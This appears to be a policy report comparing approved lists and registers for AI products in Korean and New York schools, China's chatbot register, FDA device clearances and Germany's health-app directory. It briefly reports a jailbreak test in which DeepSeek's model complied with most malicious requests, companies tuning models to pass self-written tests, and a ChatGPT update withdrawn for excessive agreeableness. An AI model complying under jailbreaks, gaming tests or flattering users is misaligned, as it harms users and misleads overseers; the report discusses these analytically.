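The industry says it invested 800 billion won, or about $520 million. At 100,000 won per subscription, publishers would have needed 8 million one-year subscriptions to recover that sum, even if running the service cost nothing. South Korea has only about 5 million school students. The investment made sense if every school had to subscribe in several subjects, as the ministry originally planned.

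In June 2026, more than ten publishers sued the government for about 200 billion won ($129 million). *AI Digital Textbook Publishers File Multi-Billion Won Damages Lawsuit Against Government*, in The Asia Business Daily, lists Donga, YBM and Visang among them. *AI textbook publishers sue government for damages, three years after policy launch* (Hong, 2026) reports that Chunjae Education and Mirae N, which probably lost the most, are preparing their own suits. The publishers argue that they invested because they trusted government policy, and the court will have to decide how far the state must compensate companies for relying on it. A separate constitutional complaint, filed in November 2025, may take two years or more.

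Chunjae Textbook began a restructuring in March 2026 that could eliminate hundreds of jobs, and i-Scream Edu and Visang have sought voluntary redundancies. Woongjin Thinkbig left the AI textbook business. The companies blame the change of policy, but Chunjae's cuts centred on Milkti, a separate digital learning service, so other problems may have contributed.

The publishers agreed not to publicise the June lawsuit. Industry sources told Herald Business that they were uncomfortable openly fighting the ministry, education offices and schools, which are still their customers. The same caution would discourage a seller from complaining publicly about a bad review, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that a list is working well.

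Established publishers bore most of the losses, but a list that politicians can cancel at short notice could still favour incumbents in the long run. Sellers will now consider the risk of a political reversal when deciding whether to seek a listing. A large publisher can survive one failed programme and bid for the next, while a start-up that has relied entirely on a government's promise may not.

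### New York City's list of barred features

New York City's school system, the largest in the United States, had been arguing about AI for at least a year before it acted. In October 2025, the panel that votes on school contracts did not approve three AI contracts, including one for the reading tutor Amira, according to NYC Public School Parents' *AI contracts did not get approved last night at the PEP* (2025), a post on a blog that opposed the contracts. By June 2026, 29 of the 51 city council members had signed a letter criticising the education department's AI guidance (GovTech's *New York City Council Asks Schools to Pause AI Adoption*, 2026).

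On 2 September 2026, eight days before the start of the school year, Mayor Zohran Mamdani announced a one-year moratorium on student-facing generative AI up to eighth grade. It covers nearly 600,000 children, or two-thirds of the city's students (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). The city would also discontinue or disable the AI components of "more than 38" products that schools had been allowed to use. At the press conference, the mayor's education adviser, Ailish Brady, said schools would stop using any product whose AI could not be turned off, and the mayor promised to send out the details of the products (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, 2026, transcript).

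Journalists obtained the names of the barred tools after more than a month of requests. Chalkbeat's *NYC barred 38 AI tools in schools* (2026) reported that the list included widely used reading and maths curriculums, student assessments, and a chatbot that the education department had developed itself. Several companies said their products didn't use the kind of AI the policy prohibited and that they didn't know why officials had flagged them.

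The companies have an interest in saying so, but the confusion was partly the city's fault. Brady had said the publisher HMH would turn off AI in its products, while HMH told Chalkbeat that its elementary reading curriculum, Into Reading, had no student-facing AI. If the city had published the list and its reasons in September, the city and the companies could have settled such disputes before classes began. Texas gave textbook publishers a chance to contest alleged errors, and a company facing removal from the country's largest school system could reasonably expect the same.

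The department did at least put its own chatbot on the list. A public body that both makes and reviews products could be tempted to treat its own more leniently, but the department did not do so in this case.

Most of the barred products had been in use under the city's existing rules, which include a privacy and data security review called ERMA. New York City Public Schools acknowledges that ERMA does not cover algorithmic bias, effects on equity, or whether a product helps students learn. The April 2026 critique *Problems with the NYC Dept. of Education's AI Guidance*, from the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy, describes the review as mainly boxes for vendors to tick. The coalition had campaigned for a moratorium and reports no tests of the approved products. But the review it describes resembles the paperwork checks common at the schools in the Internet Safety Labs survey, where vetting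 made no visible difference.

Parents had little way of knowing which products the city had approved. The coalition says that officials refused to tell the city's own AI working group which products were approved, citing non-disclosure agreements with vendors. Teachers and other staff can check a product's status on an internal portal. The city's education department (NYC DOE) has a public page about companies that receive student data, but warns that the page is not a list of "approved DOE vendors" and that some of the agreements may have expired.

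### Whether turning AI off makes a product safer

A handful of companies told Chalkbeat that they had turned off the AI in their products and that the city had cleared the products for use in schools. If the AI is really off, the products are safer because children can't get harmful answers from it. But Chalkbeat found it unclear how officials would judge whether a company had removed enough AI. Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor, told Education Week that it was very difficult, and maybe impossible, to switch off generative AI for entire schools.

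New York City requires companies to disable AI tutors for students up to eighth grade. A company that does so achieves the city's purpose, which was to keep generative AI away from younger children, so this is more than checklist compliance. But disabling a tutor doesn't improve it, and the rule gives companies no reason to compete on the safety of the AI itself. If one company's tutor gives a dangerous answer once in a million conversations and a rival's does so once in a thousand, both companies must disable their tutors, and neither gains anything in those grades by making its tutor safer.

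Students elsewhere also benefit less when a company only has to turn a feature off, because it can leave the feature on in other districts. A redesigned tutor would probably reach those districts too.

In some products, the AI is hard to separate from the rest. Amira listens to children read aloud and responds to them, and 222 city schools were using it when the mayor announced the policy. The company asked the department what the new rules meant for it. Taking the AI out of a reading tutor could remove most of what the school had paid for, whereas a maths program might keep its lessons intact without an optional chatbot. A company that sells a reading tutor like this may lose its customers even if its product has never harmed anyone.

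Microsoft's recent promises to schools may be a sign that bans can lead companies to improve their AI. Keierleber notes in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* that the promises came amid efforts across the United States to ban AI in schools. If a ban is temporary and the district says what a product must do to return, companies have an incentive to meet those conditions. New York's moratorium lasts a year, but the city has not set a safety standard that would let a product back in early.

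### The five tools approved for high schools

New York City high schools can apply to use five AI tools in pilots. The pilots may involve up to 50,000 students in total, or about 17% of the city's high schoolers. For general classes, the five tools are a binding approved list, but career and technical courses can use other AI tools under a teacher's supervision.

| Tool | What it is meant to do | Planned use by each student |
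|---|---|---|
| Quill | Help with close reading and using evidence in writing | Up to 15 minutes a week |
| Edia | Coach students through maths problems step by step | Up to 20 minutes a week |
| Brisk Teaching | Give guided practice on texts or videos a teacher has chosen | 10 to 20 minutes, once or twice a week |
| Playlab | Help with specific assignments and with examining AI answers for bias | Up to two assignments per marking period |
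| Intel AI-Ready Schools | Support semester-long projects on community problems | One class period a week |

All five tools had to pass the ERMA privacy and security review. The department also favoured tools that leave the thinking to students or let teachers design their own activities. The published criteria don't mention testing how a tool responds to a student in distress, though the department may have tested this privately. The time limits and the presence of a trained teacher reduce the risk from any tool, even a badly designed one.

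The pilots include Intel, an incumbent, but also two non-profit programs, one of which is Quill, and the mayor ruled out ChatGPT and Claude, so the choice of tools does not simply favour large companies. Approval is clearly valuable to a small organisation. In *Quill.org Selected for New York City Public Schools AI Pilot* (2026), Quill advertised its place as "one of only five" tools selected.

Parent advocates did not accept that the tools were safe enough. In *Problematic ed tech products now approved for use for NYC schools*, Haimson (2026) objected to the pilot tools and other approved products. AIM for NYC's petition, *Cancel the High School Pilots*, says that students are "not guinea pigs for big tech". Kelly Clancy, who leads Parents for AI Caution in Educational Spaces, told Education Week that the policy as a whole did not significantly change conditions for children in the city's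 schools, partly because the limits on screen time seemed unlikely to be enforced.

These objections are mostly about whether children should use AI at school and whether officials can be trusted to choose it. They don't include test results showing that Quill or Edia gives dangerous answers. The city is asking students to use these tools but has not published test results showing that their answers are safe.

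The pilots are also too small to reveal rare harms. If an AI tool seriously harmed one student in 100,000 a year, the expected number of cases among 50,000 students would be 0.5 a year, with about a 61% chance of no cases at all. With five tools and only minutes of use a week, the pilots could easily end without a serious incident even if one tool were dangerous. The city would learn more by checking samples of conversations for unsafe answers. It says it is developing a "limited evaluation plan", and an advisory coalition is due to report in April 2027.

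### Small sellers and Google

The new rules make it harder for a small company to sell to New York City schools. Principals can make smaller purchases directly from a vendor, which suits a new company that wants to start with a few schools, but they generally need a vendor with a citywide contract for larger ones. After freezing new education purchases for nearly two months, the department let principals buy software again in September, but it sent all requests under $25,000 through an extra review by its technology, legal and contracts teams. A deputy chancellor warned that the review would "take some time".

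The extra review may catch unsafe products that principals would have missed. It also adds a delay that a company with a citywide contract may not face, but another of the department's rules works against large sellers by barring schools from accepting free software that would normally cost money. A rich company therefore can't give its product away to win customers, as textbook publishers did and AI companies nearly did with federal agencies.

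Google is the hardest test of the mayor's promise to hold companies of every size to the same standards. It refused to remove AI from the search tools students use, and said that from the new year it would end access to Google Search for schools that prohibit AI tools in its software. *Can your child still access Google AI on school devices?* (Zimmer, 2026) reports that by early December the city had found a way to turn off the AI features in search and was considering other search engines. But leaving Google would be difficult because schools rely heavily on Google Classroom, its software for assignments and coursework.

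FedRAMP had a similar problem with Microsoft's GCC High, which it approved partly because agencies already depended on the product. New York has so far resisted this kind of pressure, at least on search. A small company that refused to disable its AI would have had much less bargaining power, since schools could drop its product with little disruption.

Districts have more options if they can block a feature without the seller's help. Fairfax County in Virginia built a browser plug-in that hides AI-generated answers in search results, and a Michigan district published a similar tool, as Rubin reports in *Google Says Schools Can't Have Search Without AI*. Los Angeles and Chicago are also considering switching to other search engines. If several of the largest districts left together, Google would lose far more than if one left, and might reconsider.

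### Districts that vet products themselves

Most American districts have no state list of AI products to rely on, and buying without one can go badly. Los Angeles, the country's second-largest district, bought a $3 million chatbot called Ed from the start-up AllHere and launched it in March 2024. Within about three months, AllHere had furloughed most of its staff and the district had taken the chatbot offline.

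Federal prosecutors charged AllHere's founder with fraud, alleging that she had greatly exaggerated the company's revenue to investors and falsely claimed New York City's education department as a customer. A public list of the products approved in each district would have let anyone check the claim about New York. But a review of the answers and data handling of Ed, AllHere's chatbot, might have approved it without detecting that the company was about to collapse. Certifiers of school software would also need to check whether the seller can keep running and updating it.

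In The Markup's *California's two biggest school districts botched AI deals* (2024), California superintendent Michael Matsuda said the problems in Los Angeles and San Diego showed the need to vet AI companies' claims. Another expert in the article suggested using outside evaluators such as the non-profit Project Unicorn. Project Unicorn mainly checks whether products can exchange data properly with a school's other systems, so its review would probably not have exposed AllHere's finances either.

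Los Angeles has more staff and money than almost any other district, so its failure supports the case for a central review. New York City's experience is a reason for caution, because the city reviews products for a school system about as large as many states' and still approved some whose AI it later decided students shouldn't use.

Vermont's bill H.650 began as a plan for the state, rather than school districts, to certify products, but lawmakers settled for a register on which companies attest that they comply with privacy law. Attestation costs a small seller much less than a review. But it will do little to stop a company willing to lie, and tests for Utah's education board showed how unreliable companies' own documents can be.

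### How the two cases fit the four outcomes

| Possible outcome | South Korea | New York City |
|---|---|---|
| Lists raise safety | Unknown. The audit covered the programme's preparation and use, not harm to students | Probably, for younger children whose AI features are really off. Unknown for the high-school pilots |
| Lists entrench incumbents | Established publishers lost heavily, though the risk of another reversal may deter smaller rivals | Some support. Small purchases face extra review, and Google has more bargaining power than other sellers, but non-profits won two of the five pilot places |
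| Lists encourage checklist compliance | Unknown. Nobody appears to have compared review results with how products performed in class | Plausible for the privacy review. Disabling AI features meets the moratorium's actual purpose |
| Lists stop informing buyers | Partly. Approval did not tell schools whether students would use a product | Strong support. Parents could not see what was approved, and approval did not cover what the city later objected to |

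Neither case can show whether careful review makes AI products safer. Reviewers examined little before approving products, and South Korea's lawmakers and New York's mayor later acted against AI as a category, so a product's approval or removal is almost no evidence of its quality. Public opinion could also shift back toward accepting AI in schools. Both New York and Los Angeles had blocked ChatGPT by early 2023, but New York's chancellor was ready to "embrace" it by that May, according to Tech Policy Press' *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (2026).

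Comparing test scores in Daegu and Sejong would give only weak evidence of whether AI textbooks help students learn, because scores would differ for many other reasons and most students barely used the textbooks. New York could get better evidence if more high schools apply for its pilots than it can accept. The city could then choose among them by lottery and compare the schools that got a tool with those that didn't. This would be a fair test of whether the tools help students learn, and the city could use the chosen schools' chat logs to measure how often each tool gives an unsafe answer.

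## National registers of AI services and medical AI

National registers admit products one at a time, whereas South Korea and New York City made sweeping decisions about AI in schools. Researchers can therefore use the registers to track how many products get in, who sells them and how many leave. China keeps a register of generative AI services, and the United States lists medical devices that use AI. Germany's directory of health apps is much smaller, but officials there regularly remove apps if the makers can't prove that the apps help patients.

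### China's register of generative AI services

Before a company in China offers the public a generative AI service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, it must file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe a "dual filing" process in which the company files its algorithms with the national CAC and the generative AI service with the CAC's provincial office.

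The register grew from 64 services in December 2023 to 302 a year later, according to Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025), and to 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The regulator added 48 in January and February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). Digital Policy Alert lists another 72 for March and April, bringing the total to 868. About 30 services joined each month in early 2026, compared with 37 a month in 2025.

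These totals from the regulator don't show how many of the services come from small companies, because they count only services and one company can file several. The register names each company that files, so a researcher could look up their sizes. By location, Beijing had more than 200 of the services, or 30% of the national total, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026).

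A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model registers the app with the local regulator, which is simpler than completing a national filing. Companies had registered 435 such apps by the end of 2025 and 530 by the end of April 2026. Each app must display the name and filing number of the model it uses, according to a Beijing notice republished by the financial news service 智通財經 (2025). Local registration probably saves small companies a lot of testing, but it also makes them customers of the companies that own filed models. An app maker can change how a model behaves through its own instructions, so the model's filing number is limited evidence of how the app behaves.

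### What the self-test measures

Companies test their own services using the methods in the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect in November 2025. Officials and outside laboratories can use the same methods. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial violations, harm to other people's rights, and failure to meet the needs of sensitive services such as medical advice.

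| Test | Questions the company must prepare | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | At least 2,000, covering all 31 risks | At least 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of the listed risks |
| Questions the service should refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the service should answer | At least 500 | At least 300 | No more than 5% refused |

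The last test checks for needless refusals. A service must answer questions on subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, as well as health. The samples are large enough to give precise results. A service that gives acceptable answers 88% of the time would have only about a 3% chance of reaching 90% on a sample of 1,000.

However, each company writes its own test questions, so two services with the same score may have faced tests of very different difficulty. A company can also keep adjusting its model until it passes. Companies must update their questions every month, which makes it harder to train a model on a fixed test, but they also write the updates.

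The standard gives political content much more weight than most physical dangers. A company needs at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups, which include subversion, separatism and harm to the national image. It needs at least 20 for each of the other 14 risks, which include danger to someone's physical or mental health. If a company prepares 2,000 questions and only 20 are about health dangers, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about ten of those, and the service could answer all ten dangerously and still score 99%.

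The refusal test has the same bias, since it is only required to cover the first two groups. Those groups include terrorism and the promotion of violence, so a company can't ignore criminal harm altogether. But a service could pass with little testing of how it responds to a user who asks about suicide.

Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, along with universities, state bodies and younger companies such as MiniMax. Companies have to score 90% on questions they write themselves, which doesn't look like the kind of barrier to rivals that Leland warned of. The paperwork may be a bigger barrier, because companies also have to document their training data, staff training and security audits. In the introduction to its translation of the Standardization Administration of China's text, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology wrote that it was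 unclear how enforceable the stricter measures were, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete.

### Whether registered models are safer

In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published one of the few relevant outside tests, which compared DeepSeek's models with American models whose makers did not have to register them in China. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. On political subjects, DeepSeek's models repeated about four times as many claims that CAISI considered misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

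This pattern fits a test that concentrates on political content, but it is weak evidence about the effects of registration. CAISI ran the downloadable models on its own computers, without any filters that DeepSeek adds to its registered service in China. CAISI also tested them before the current standard came into force, although an earlier version dates from February 2024. CAISI belongs to a government that sees Chinese AI as a rival, and the American models it tested came from companies with large safety teams. DeepSeek's models might have been even easier to misuse without registration.

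A fairer study would test the same service before and after filing, with separate scores for political content, self-harm, and help with crimes such as hacking. No such study appears to exist. Researchers also can't easily find unregistered Chinese chatbots for comparison, because the law keeps most of them off the public market.

### The FDA list and substantial equivalence

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise most medical devices, including software that reads scans, before companies can sell them. It also publishes a list of authorised devices that use AI, but hospitals may buy an authorised AI device that is not on the list. The FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* notes that some devices appear only in a later update, after the agency has published a summary of its decision.

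According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), the list had 1,614 entries in September 2026, of which 1,553 went through a process called 510(k). In this process, a company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate. Another 40 used the De Novo process, which is for new kinds of device with no predicate. Only 21 went through premarket approval, the strictest process, which the FDA uses for high-risk devices.

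The company first chooses a predicate. As *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* explains, this choice determines how the FDA classifies the device, which special rules apply, and what evidence of safety and effectiveness the device has to match. The company then submits a description of the device and its test results, and the FDA decides whether the device is close enough to the predicate.

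Equivalence means only that a device adds no new safety hazards and works at least as well as its predicate, according to *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*. If the predicate is ineffective, the new device may be ineffective too. By one estimate the paper cites, about 4.3% of devices have a predicate that its maker has recalled.

Suppose one company uses stored scans to show that its software finds tumours about as well as an older program. A second company then matches the first, and a third matches the second. The FDA could clear all three without anyone checking whether patients do better when doctors use them. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* argues that gaps in evidence spread along such chains of comparisons. A careful test on stored scans may be good evidence that software finds tumours, but finding a tumour earlier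 doesn't always help the patient.

### Who gets AI devices cleared

Most AI medical devices are for radiology, and most come from young companies. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026) analyses all 1,430 authorisations up to the end of 2025, which went to 576 manufacturers.

| Type of manufacturer | Companies | Authorisations | Average per company | Share in radiology |
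|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large incumbents | 70 | 385 (27%) | 5.5 | 93% |
| Start-ups | 474 | 928 (65%) | 2.0 | 72% |
| Other small and medium-sized companies | 27 | 104 (7%) | 3.9 | 64% |
| Technology companies | 5 | 13 (1%) | 2.6 | 23% |

Radiology's share of authorisations rose to 86% in 2020–2022, then fell to 78% over the next three years. Start-ups have helped broaden the list because they are more likely than incumbents to work in other specialties. Lee and Youn suggest that scanner makers use AI to support their existing hardware business, which newer companies don't have.

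These figures make it unlikely that FDA review keeps entrants out altogether, but they don't show how many start-ups gave up before applying or whether hospitals bought the cleared products. The definition of a start-up is also broad, including any private company founded since 2010 that is still at an early stage or hasn't sold shares to the public. Lee and Youn classified smaller manufacturers partly by their names and founding dates. Updated versions of a device count as separate authorisations, which makes companies with established products look more innovative than they are.

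### Whether equivalence rewards the first device

The first device of its kind usually faces a slower review than those that follow. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, examined 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. The median review took 372 days for De Novo devices, which have no predicate (a similar device already legally marketed), and 151 days for devices with one. Once the FDA has authorised a De Novo device, competitors can cite it as a predicate and take the shorter route.

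Ariel Stern's earlier study of high-risk devices, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), found a similar pattern. The first company to seek approval for a new kind of device waited 7.2 months (34%) longer than the companies that followed. Stern estimated the cost of such a delay at upwards of 7% of the total cost of bringing the device to market. Smaller companies were less likely to go first, according to an account of the research by the Smith School of Business. Those devices went through stricter review than most AI software, so the exact figures may not apply to AI.

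The delay was mostly unrelated to how new the technology was. Stern suggested that the FDA could reduce the uncertainty by publishing guidance earlier and communicating better with companies. An authority setting up an AI list could do the same by publishing its tests before the first company applies. Otherwise the first applicant helps pay to work out the rules that its competitors will use.

The first company to get clearance does have the market to itself for a time. Cleared companies can also use a shorter process, the "Special" 510(k), for changes to their own devices. In 2024, 20 of the 159 equivalence clearances were of this kind. But there is little sign that new entrants must rely on a few early devices. Almarie and colleagues counted 141 different predicates, only 14 of which were used by more than one new device.

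### Recalls and missing clinical studies

Researchers can use recalls to check whether weak evidence at clearance leads to problems later. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to FDA recall records. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, some more than once, and 43% of the 182 recalls came within a year of clearance. The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error.

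The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). They were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push those companies to launch too quickly. Public companies may also have more customers, which would make it more likely that someone discovers a fault, and the analysis didn't adjust for how widely hospitals used each device.

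*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a later study, found a weaker link. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices it followed.

| Type of device | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information on clinical studies missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
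| Software only | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

The difference in recall rates between devices with and without clinical studies shrank once Ren and colleagues accounted for other features, such as whether the device included hardware, which had a much stronger link to recall. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, their model predicted a 3.7% chance of recall in the first year if it had a clinical study and 4.9% if it didn't. Devices with missing information on clinical studies had a 39% higher rate of recall than devices with a study, but the margin of error ran from 16% lower to three and a half times as high.

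The two studies drew on largely the same FDA list, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. Together they make it plausible that devices without clinical studies are riskier, but they don't show that requiring a study would prevent recalls, because companies that run clinical studies may be more careful in other ways.

Recalls are also an incomplete measure of safety. A company may fix faulty software through an ordinary update that doesn't appear in recall records. Software that misses one tumour in 50 may not be recalled if doctors blame each miss on a difficult scan. Software-only devices may have a low recall rate because they are safer or because their failures are harder to notice. An AI tutor's failures would also be hard to notice, and schools have no national system for reporting them.

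### Germany's provisional listings

German doctors can prescribe health apps known as DiGA, and public health insurance pays for them. The Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices decides which apps enter the official DiGA directory. Patients can use other apps at their own expense, so the directory is binding only for insurance funding. Many listed apps teach fixed exercises, for example for anxiety or back pain, and don't rely on AI.

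An app can join the list permanently if its maker already has proof of benefit, or provisionally if it doesn't yet. A provisional listing lasts a year, and the institute often extends it to two, according to a document published by the Bundestag, Germany's parliament. If the maker can't then show that the app improves patients' health or care, the institute removes it.

By the end of 2024, 56 apps had entered provisionally, and the institute had removed nine of them, according to the GKV-Spitzenverband, the association of public health insurers. A year later, 60 had entered provisionally, and the institute had confirmed 34 and removed 16, according to the insurers' 2025 report, as quoted by BVMed, a medical technology industry group. The institute had confirmed about two-thirds of the 50 apps it had decided on. It restricted the use of one in five of those it confirmed, so only a little over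 half of the 50 kept their original scope.

Mittelstand Cafe's *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen* (2026) reports that the directory contained 62 apps in October 2026. Of these, 50 were listed permanently and 30 were for mental health.

A permanent place in the directory is better evidence of benefit than a Chinese filing number or an FDA equivalence decision. According to the *DiGA-Report 2025* (2026) from the app makers' association, the Spitzenverband Digitale Gesundheitsversorgung, makers of permanently listed apps have consistently submitted randomised trials. These trials at least compare patients who use an app with patients who don't, although patients usually know whether they have been given the app, and those who expect it to help may report feeling better.

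The dispute is over who should pay while evidence is still being gathered. Makers largely set their own prices in the first year, then negotiate with the insurers. First-year prices have typically been about €500 to €600 for a 90-day prescription, while negotiated prices have averaged a little over €200. The insurers say this freedom greatly inflates prices. Spitzenverband Digitale Gesundheitsversorgung (2025) replies that maximum prices apply from the first day, under rules the insurers helped negotiate.

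Both descriptions can be accurate, because a maximum price may be far above the price insurers later agree to. The GKV-Spitzenverband's *DiGA-Bericht gemäß § 33a Absatz 6 SGB V* reports that several makers cut their prices during the trial period in 2025, which reduced what they might have to repay after negotiations. In August 2026, *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen*, a statement from the AOK-Bundesverband, a large group of public insurers, called for an end to unregulated first-year prices and for stricter proof of benefit.

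Provisional listing helps entrants by letting them earn money while they run a trial. But patients spent up to two years using apps that were never shown to be worth using, and everyone with public insurance helped pay for them. A state could provisionally list AI tutors at a low fixed price and limit the number of schools that use them. The limit would also make it easier to remove a product that failed, which FedRAMP found difficult with Microsoft's GCC High.

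Since July 2026, Germany has required makers to record how often and for how long patients use the apps. Their first reports are due by 15 April 2027.

### How the three registers compare

| | China | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| What reviewers look at | Answers to test questions and company records | Usually, similarity to an earlier device | Benefit to patients, plus data protection and quality |
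| Who bears the cost | The company; less for apps built on a filed model | The company, especially the first of its kind | The company pays for the trial; insurers pay for the app meanwhile |
| How products leave | The regulator's totals show additions, not removals | Recalls, which often lead to a repair and not a withdrawal | Removal if the maker fails to prove a benefit |
| Main strength of the counts | Show rapid entry | Show many start-ups | Show that officials remove products |

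Germany's removal of 16 apps from its directory is the best evidence here that a register can raise quality, since apps that failed to show a benefit lost their funding. However, the removals concern effectiveness more than safety, and some of the apps might have failed even without a directory. Hundreds of services have met China's criteria, which could reflect either real improvement or checklist compliance.

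None of the counts shows incumbents shutting everyone else out. Germany's list grew the slowest, with only four more provisional entries in 2025, possibly because trials are expensive. BVMed blames unclear or very demanding requirements for some of the failures. But demand from doctors and patients could also be weak, and the directory doesn't include apps that companies decided not to build.

### What a comparison group can add

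Most Chinese chatbots and American medical devices need approval before they can reach the public, so researchers have few unapproved products to compare with approved ones. They can instead study what happens when the rules change.

Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared older types of medical device for which the FDA had loosened the rules, such as soft contact lenses, with similar types whose rules had stayed the same. When the FDA moved devices from its strictest class to the middle one, the number of companies entering with their first device rose tenfold. Some rates of reported harm also rose, but the increases were not statistically significant. When the FDA moved lower-risk devices from the middle class, where equivalence review applies, to the least strict one, entry by new companies tripled, prices for related medical procedures fell by a quarter, and reports of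 harm decreased.

Rogers attributes the fall in harm partly to lawsuits, because companies lost the legal protection that came with FDA review. The safety improvements were greatest among large companies, which can't escape a big claim by going bankrupt. Lawsuits would be a weaker safeguard for AI tutors, whose harms are harder to trace. The devices were also established products with known risks, unlike most AI software.

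Testing looks more valuable when a product is new. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* used differences between European and American device rules to estimate the effects of testing before sale. It found that without information from regulatory tests, the risk would shut down the market, as in Akerlof's theory. It estimated that American requirements came close to maximizing the combined gains to buyers and sellers, and that Europe could increase those gains by 20% with more testing before sale.

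A government could test whether its AI register improves safety by phasing it in. For example, it could require reviews of AI reading tutors in the first year and AI maths tutors in the second, and run the same unannounced safety tests on both throughout. If reading tutors improved more in the first year, and maths tutors caught up in the second, the register would be a likely cause.

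## How long a listing describes a product that keeps changing

Reviewers examine a product as it is on one date, but buyers may rely on the result for years. The seller may change the product in the meantime. Its risks may also change even if the product doesn't. Hackers may find a new weakness, or pupils may start confiding in an AI tutor that reviewers tested only on algebra. The test can also stop being useful for comparing products once nearly all of them get top marks. More frequent reviews catch changes to the product, but repeating the same test won't reveal a new risk or help a school choose among products that all pass it.

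### A formula for outdated listings

Suppose a product undergoes material changes, meaning changes big enough to affect a review, at random and at an average rate of r a year. The chance that the version reviewers tested is still the current one after t years is e^(−rt). If the certifier reviews the product every T years, the tested version is current for an average share of the cycle equal to

(1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

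The table compares a schoolbook revised about every five years with an AI model that runs on its developer's computers and changes about four times a year. The rates are illustrative.

| Product | Changes a year (r) | Time between reviews (T) | Chance the tested version is current just before the next review | Average over the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 0.2 | 6 years | 30% | 58% |
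| Hosted AI model | 4 | 2 years | Under 0.1% | 12% |
| Hosted AI model | 4 | 1 year | 2% | 25% |
| Hosted AI model | 4 | 1 month | 72% | 85% |

Two years is the normal term of an ST4S assessment.

The formula assumes that reviews are instant. If a review takes three months and the developer keeps updating the model, the 25% for a yearly review falls to 9%, because the developer has often replaced the tested version by the time approval arrives.

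An outdated listing can still be right, since many updates leave safety unchanged or improve it. If only one update in 20 would make the AI model fail a retest, such an update would arrive once every five years on average, and a listing reviewed yearly would still be right about 91% of the time. But a certifier can't tell which updates would cause a failure without testing them.

### How often AI models change

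Four changes a year may be too low for the leading developers. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026 and had replaced it at the top of its range with GPT-6 Astra by September. *Results*, kept by ARC Prize, a non-profit that tests AI reasoning, dates GPT-6.2 to 17 November. That is two replacements in just over four months, or between five and six a year. *Results* also lists three versions of Google's Gemini 4 between 13 October and 12 November.

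A new model doesn't always replace an old one, and a tutoring company can keep using the old one for a while, so its product may change less often than the release record suggests. But developers can also change a model without changing its name. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the chatbot too agreeable. A list that named only "ChatGPT" would not have reflected either change.

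### Tests that stop telling products apart

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that ARC Prize launched in March 2026, went from too hard to nearly too easy within months. Players must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper introducing the test, the score compares how many actions a model takes with how many a human needs.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the developer's tools |
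|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models | Under 1% | No score |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | No comparable score |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In March the leading models all failed the test, so it was no use for ranking them. By November the top scores on ARC Prize's results page, for models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, were between 97.7% and 100%, which makes the models hard to compare. The standard setup is still hard enough to be informative.

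A test that can't rank the best products can still identify weak ones. Five smaller models from October and November scored under 6% on ARC-AGI-3. On ARC-AGI-1, the oldest test in the series, five leading models all scored 98.5%, while the weakest recent model scored 22.7%. A certifier could use such a test as a minimum standard, but it would give the leaders no reason to compete.

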